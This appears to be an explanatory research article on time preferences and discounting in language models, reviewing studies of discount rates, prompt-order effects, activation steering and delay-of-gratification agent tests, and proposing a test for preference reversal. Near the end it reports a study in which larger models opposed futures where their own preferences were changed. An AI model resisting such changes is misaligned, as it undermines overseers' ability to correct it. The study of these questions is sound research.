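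Suppose a user asks a model to choose between the 60 points on day 4 and the 100 on day 5. During training, the model's reward would come at the end of its answer. If both answers were 20 tokens long, a per-token discount of γ = 0.98 would multiply either reward by 0.68. The discount would favour neither option, so the model would learn to choose whichever one the people or programs grading it scored higher.

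If the graders preferred the 100 points when both rewards were days away, but preferred the 60 points when those were available immediately, the model would learn to reverse its preference. This could happen even with γ = 1. A model may also pick up human attitudes to waiting from the human writing it learns from before reinforcement learning. A consistent training objective can therefore produce a model whose stated preferences are inconsistent. Experiments on current models' choices could test whether they have such preferences.

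If a model did learn this pattern and also made plans, its reversals would be as foreseeable as the hyperbolic agent's. They would be errors if its answers only varied with the wording of the question. Developers can also change a model's preferences by retraining it between day 0 and day 4, and the new version might then drop the old one's plan even if both versions were consistent.

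## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers measure a language model's time preferences much as they measure a person's. They ask it many times to choose between a sum of money now and another later, and vary the later sum. The later sum at which the model chooses each option half the time is its indifference point for that delay. If it is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, money a year away has a weight of 0.5. The researchers repeat this for several delays and fit a curve to the weights.

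In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a hyperbolic curve fit the discount weights closely, while an exponential curve fit poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the researchers left out the rest.

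The shape of a discount curve doesn't show how much weight a model gives the distant future, so it doesn't support the conclusion that larger models give it considerable weight. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives money 60 months away a weight of 0.016, while an exponential discounter that takes off 1% a month gives it 0.55.

### Estimates that disagree

In June 2026, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard 27-choice psychological questionnaire. Claude and Gemini both had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 per day, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a rate of 0.0025. The rate for people is about 0.013. At the human rate, money loses half its value when delayed by 77 days, compared with 625 days at Claude's rate.

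The researchers then varied the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model's answer flipped. Measured this way, Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, making it more impatient than people. Its answer flipped on 26 of the 27 questions. When it was made to write out its reasoning first, its answer flipped on only ten, and it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Sometimes its reasoning favored the immediate money but its answer was to wait. The larger Qwen3-8B flipped on more questions with written reasoning (12) than without (8).

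*EconEvals* (2025) had 16 models choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a slightly larger sum after one of four delays, from one month to five years. The models' choices implied interest rates of 3.8% to 11.4% a year. For most models, a single rate described the choices at all four delays well, as exponential discounting predicts.

The table converts these estimates into the sum in six months that would be worth the same as $100 now.

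| Measurement | Subject | Sum in six months |
|---|---|---|
| *EconEvals* | 16 models | $102 to $106 |
| Questionnaire | Claude and Gemini | $129 |
| Questionnaire | Qwen3-4B | $146 |
| Questionnaire | People | $337 |
| Search for the flip | Qwen3-4B (median) | $428 |

Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts. A model that chooses for a user and explains its choice may treat the question as one about interest rates. The range of offers matters too. *EconEvals* offered at most $115 after six months, so a model that would accept no less than $129 would have refused every offer, and the study could not have measured its discount rate.

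Small models may not have an orderly discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. Even with written reasoning, Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for a longer delay, which is the opposite of discounting. Qwen3-8B needed larger premiums for longer delays, though it discounted little over short ones. The paper's formula makes the premium a linear function of the delay, as hyperbolic discounting does, so it could not be used to test whether an exponential curve would fit better.

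*Artificial Finance* (2025) fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to seven models and found them patient compared with people in 53 countries. Four models had a δ above 1, as if money became more valuable with delay. Gemini's median β was 1.13, so it gave delayed money extra weight. With that β and a δ of 0.55, an agent in the running example would plan to take the 60 points but then wait for the 100. The hyperbolic agent reverses its choice in the opposite direction.

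Time preferences are also easy to change. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, instead altered a model's internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between short-term and long-term answers to general questions, then shifted it towards one or the other while the model advised a user about money. Over delays from an hour to ten years, the later sum had to be on average 2.67 times the immediate one before the model favoured it. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and equally strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. A model altered in this way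 between making a plan and carrying it out would resemble the agent whose discount factor someone else changes.

### Thirty models and a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also gave a time horizon. When the horizon was one, two or five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time.

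Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the smaller sum every time in these cases. Only frontier models scored between 95% and 100%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the study's main model, scored about 50% because it nearly always picked whichever option came first.

Choosing the short-term option is correct for any horizon under ten years, because the larger sum arrives after exactly ten years. The researchers think the Claude models do this by following a crude rule, but the correct rule would produce the same choices. When the horizon was 20 or 50 years, the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options, which is better evidence of a shortcut.

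The order of the options can also make a model appear to have a moderate time preference. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it was presented second and 17% when it was presented first. The average of 55% is therefore weak evidence of how patient the model is. Passing the deadline test shows that a model can rule out a payment that comes too late, but the test doesn't show how the model discounts payments that arrive in time.

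The newest models tested in these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The studies published since August 2026 mostly tested older or smaller models.

### What a hyperbolic fit can show

All these studies ask about different delays at a single moment. Like answers from people questioned on a single day, the models' answers show the shape of a discount curve, but not whether a model would drop a plan as a reward drew near. GPT-4o's curve might restart every day or stay fixed to a starting date, and only a curve that restarts would cause reversals. The formula in *Sparks of Rationality* uses only the gap between the two payments, not the wait before the earlier one, so it could not detect a reversal even if the answers contained one.

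A model might also reproduce a pattern from human writing. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* quotes Ainslie's well-known example, in which most adults say they would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, but almost none prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Training data probably contains many such examples, and larger models may reproduce them better, which could explain why the hyperbolic fit improves with scale. What people write can differ from what they do. Real heroin users are more impatient than other people, but when Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user and write out its reasoning, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and talked about recovery.

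Doubt about payment is another possible cause. Qwen3-4B's answers mentioned inflation and missed opportunities even when they described a payment a week away as guaranteed. As in Sozou's derivation, a model that allows for an unknown risk of losing the money could have a hyperbolic discount curve and still stick to its plans.

Inconsistent answers can also distort the curve. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a discount factor from a model's choices over several steps, and separately estimates how precisely the model chooses and how much it tends to repeat its last action. This helps distinguish short-sightedness from random choice. But the method uses the same discount factor at every step, so it assumes time consistency instead of testing it.

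A fitted curve still helps predict where a preference reversal might occur. If Claude really discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.0016 per day and restarts its curve from the present at each choice, it should prefer $150 to $100 paid a year earlier when the $100 is more than 105 days away, and switch to the $100 when it is closer.

### A test for reversal in a deployed agent

A test of self-conflict has to follow the same agent through time. The running example could serve as one:

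1. On day 0, the agent plans whether to take 60 points on day 4 or 100 on day 5. It knows that it can choose again on day 4.
2. In half of the runs, the agent can pay 2 points on day 0 for a lock that removes the 60-point option.
3. The agent does other work until day 4. It can see the date but learns nothing new about the rewards.
4. On day 4, it chooses again. If it bought the lock, it can open it only by paying 12 points, which is more than the 10 points a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 would gain by taking the 60.

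| Agent | Plan on day 0 | Choice on day 4 without a lock | Buys the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 100 | No |
| Naive hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 | 60 | No |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| Chooses at random | Either | Either | Half the time |

Many runs are necessary because an agent that chooses at random will sometimes switch from 100 to 60, though it should switch from 60 to 100 just as often. The researchers should also sell a lock that removes an option the agent would never want, such as 10 points on day 4. An agent that buys this lock too may just have learned that commitment sounds sensible.

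Some runs should show the agent its earlier plan and others should hide it. An agent that sees the plan may repeat it just to be consistent. If the plan is hidden, a different choice shows that the agent's preference has changed, but the agent isn't knowingly breaking a plan.

The reward is harder to design. If the prompt tells the agent to collect as many points as possible, waiting is correct and switching is a mistake. Without that instruction, the agent may have no reason to collect points. One option is to offer something useful for the agent's task, such as extra computing time, as long as getting it a day later does not hurt the task.

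The test should also vary the stated date separately from the number of steps the agent takes, since the agent's preferences might depend on either. Researchers could check the test by using Mráz and Shenk's method to make an agent more impatient just before day 4. If the test can't detect this change, it probably can't detect a natural one.

### Agents that wait for a larger reward

The closest experiments with agents adapt the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get two. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents up to 20 chances to take a reward of 1 and end the task. Agents that never took it received 2. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were tested over 84,540 runs. Agents took the smaller reward in 17.6% of runs, and in 6.2% they took it at the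 first opportunity.

About two thirds of the agents that took the smaller reward had already waited at least once. Impatience might explain why an agent takes the smaller reward at once, but neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting explains why it would wait for a while and then give in. The smaller reward is always available immediately, while the larger one gets closer with every step, so an agent that prefers to wait when 20 steps remain has even more reason to wait when 19 remain. This is true of any discount function that falls with delay.

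The agents' explanations for giving in changed over time. Of those that gave in early, 43% mentioned a craving or impulse, compared with 16% of those that gave in late. Of the late group, 20% mentioned fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models had most likely learned how people talk about self-control, and that the task may also have encouraged these explanations.

The odds of giving in at any step were almost nine times higher for an agent prompted to play a child than for one prompted to play an adult. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion study of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, found that 24.1% of agents gave in, about half of them at the first opportunity. Almost all agents waited when the prompts gave them neither an age nor a craving for sweets. Requiring agents to question themselves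 before each choice made them more likely to give in. Neither study asked the agents for a plan beforehand or let them bind themselves to one.

Mazeika and colleagues tested something closer to the motive for self-binding. They asked models to compare possible futures, including some in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such futures when the reversal affected a strong preference. A sophisticated agent, which foresees its own preference reversals, would restrict its later choices for a similar reason. But these models only compared descriptions and did not have to give up anything to prevent the change.
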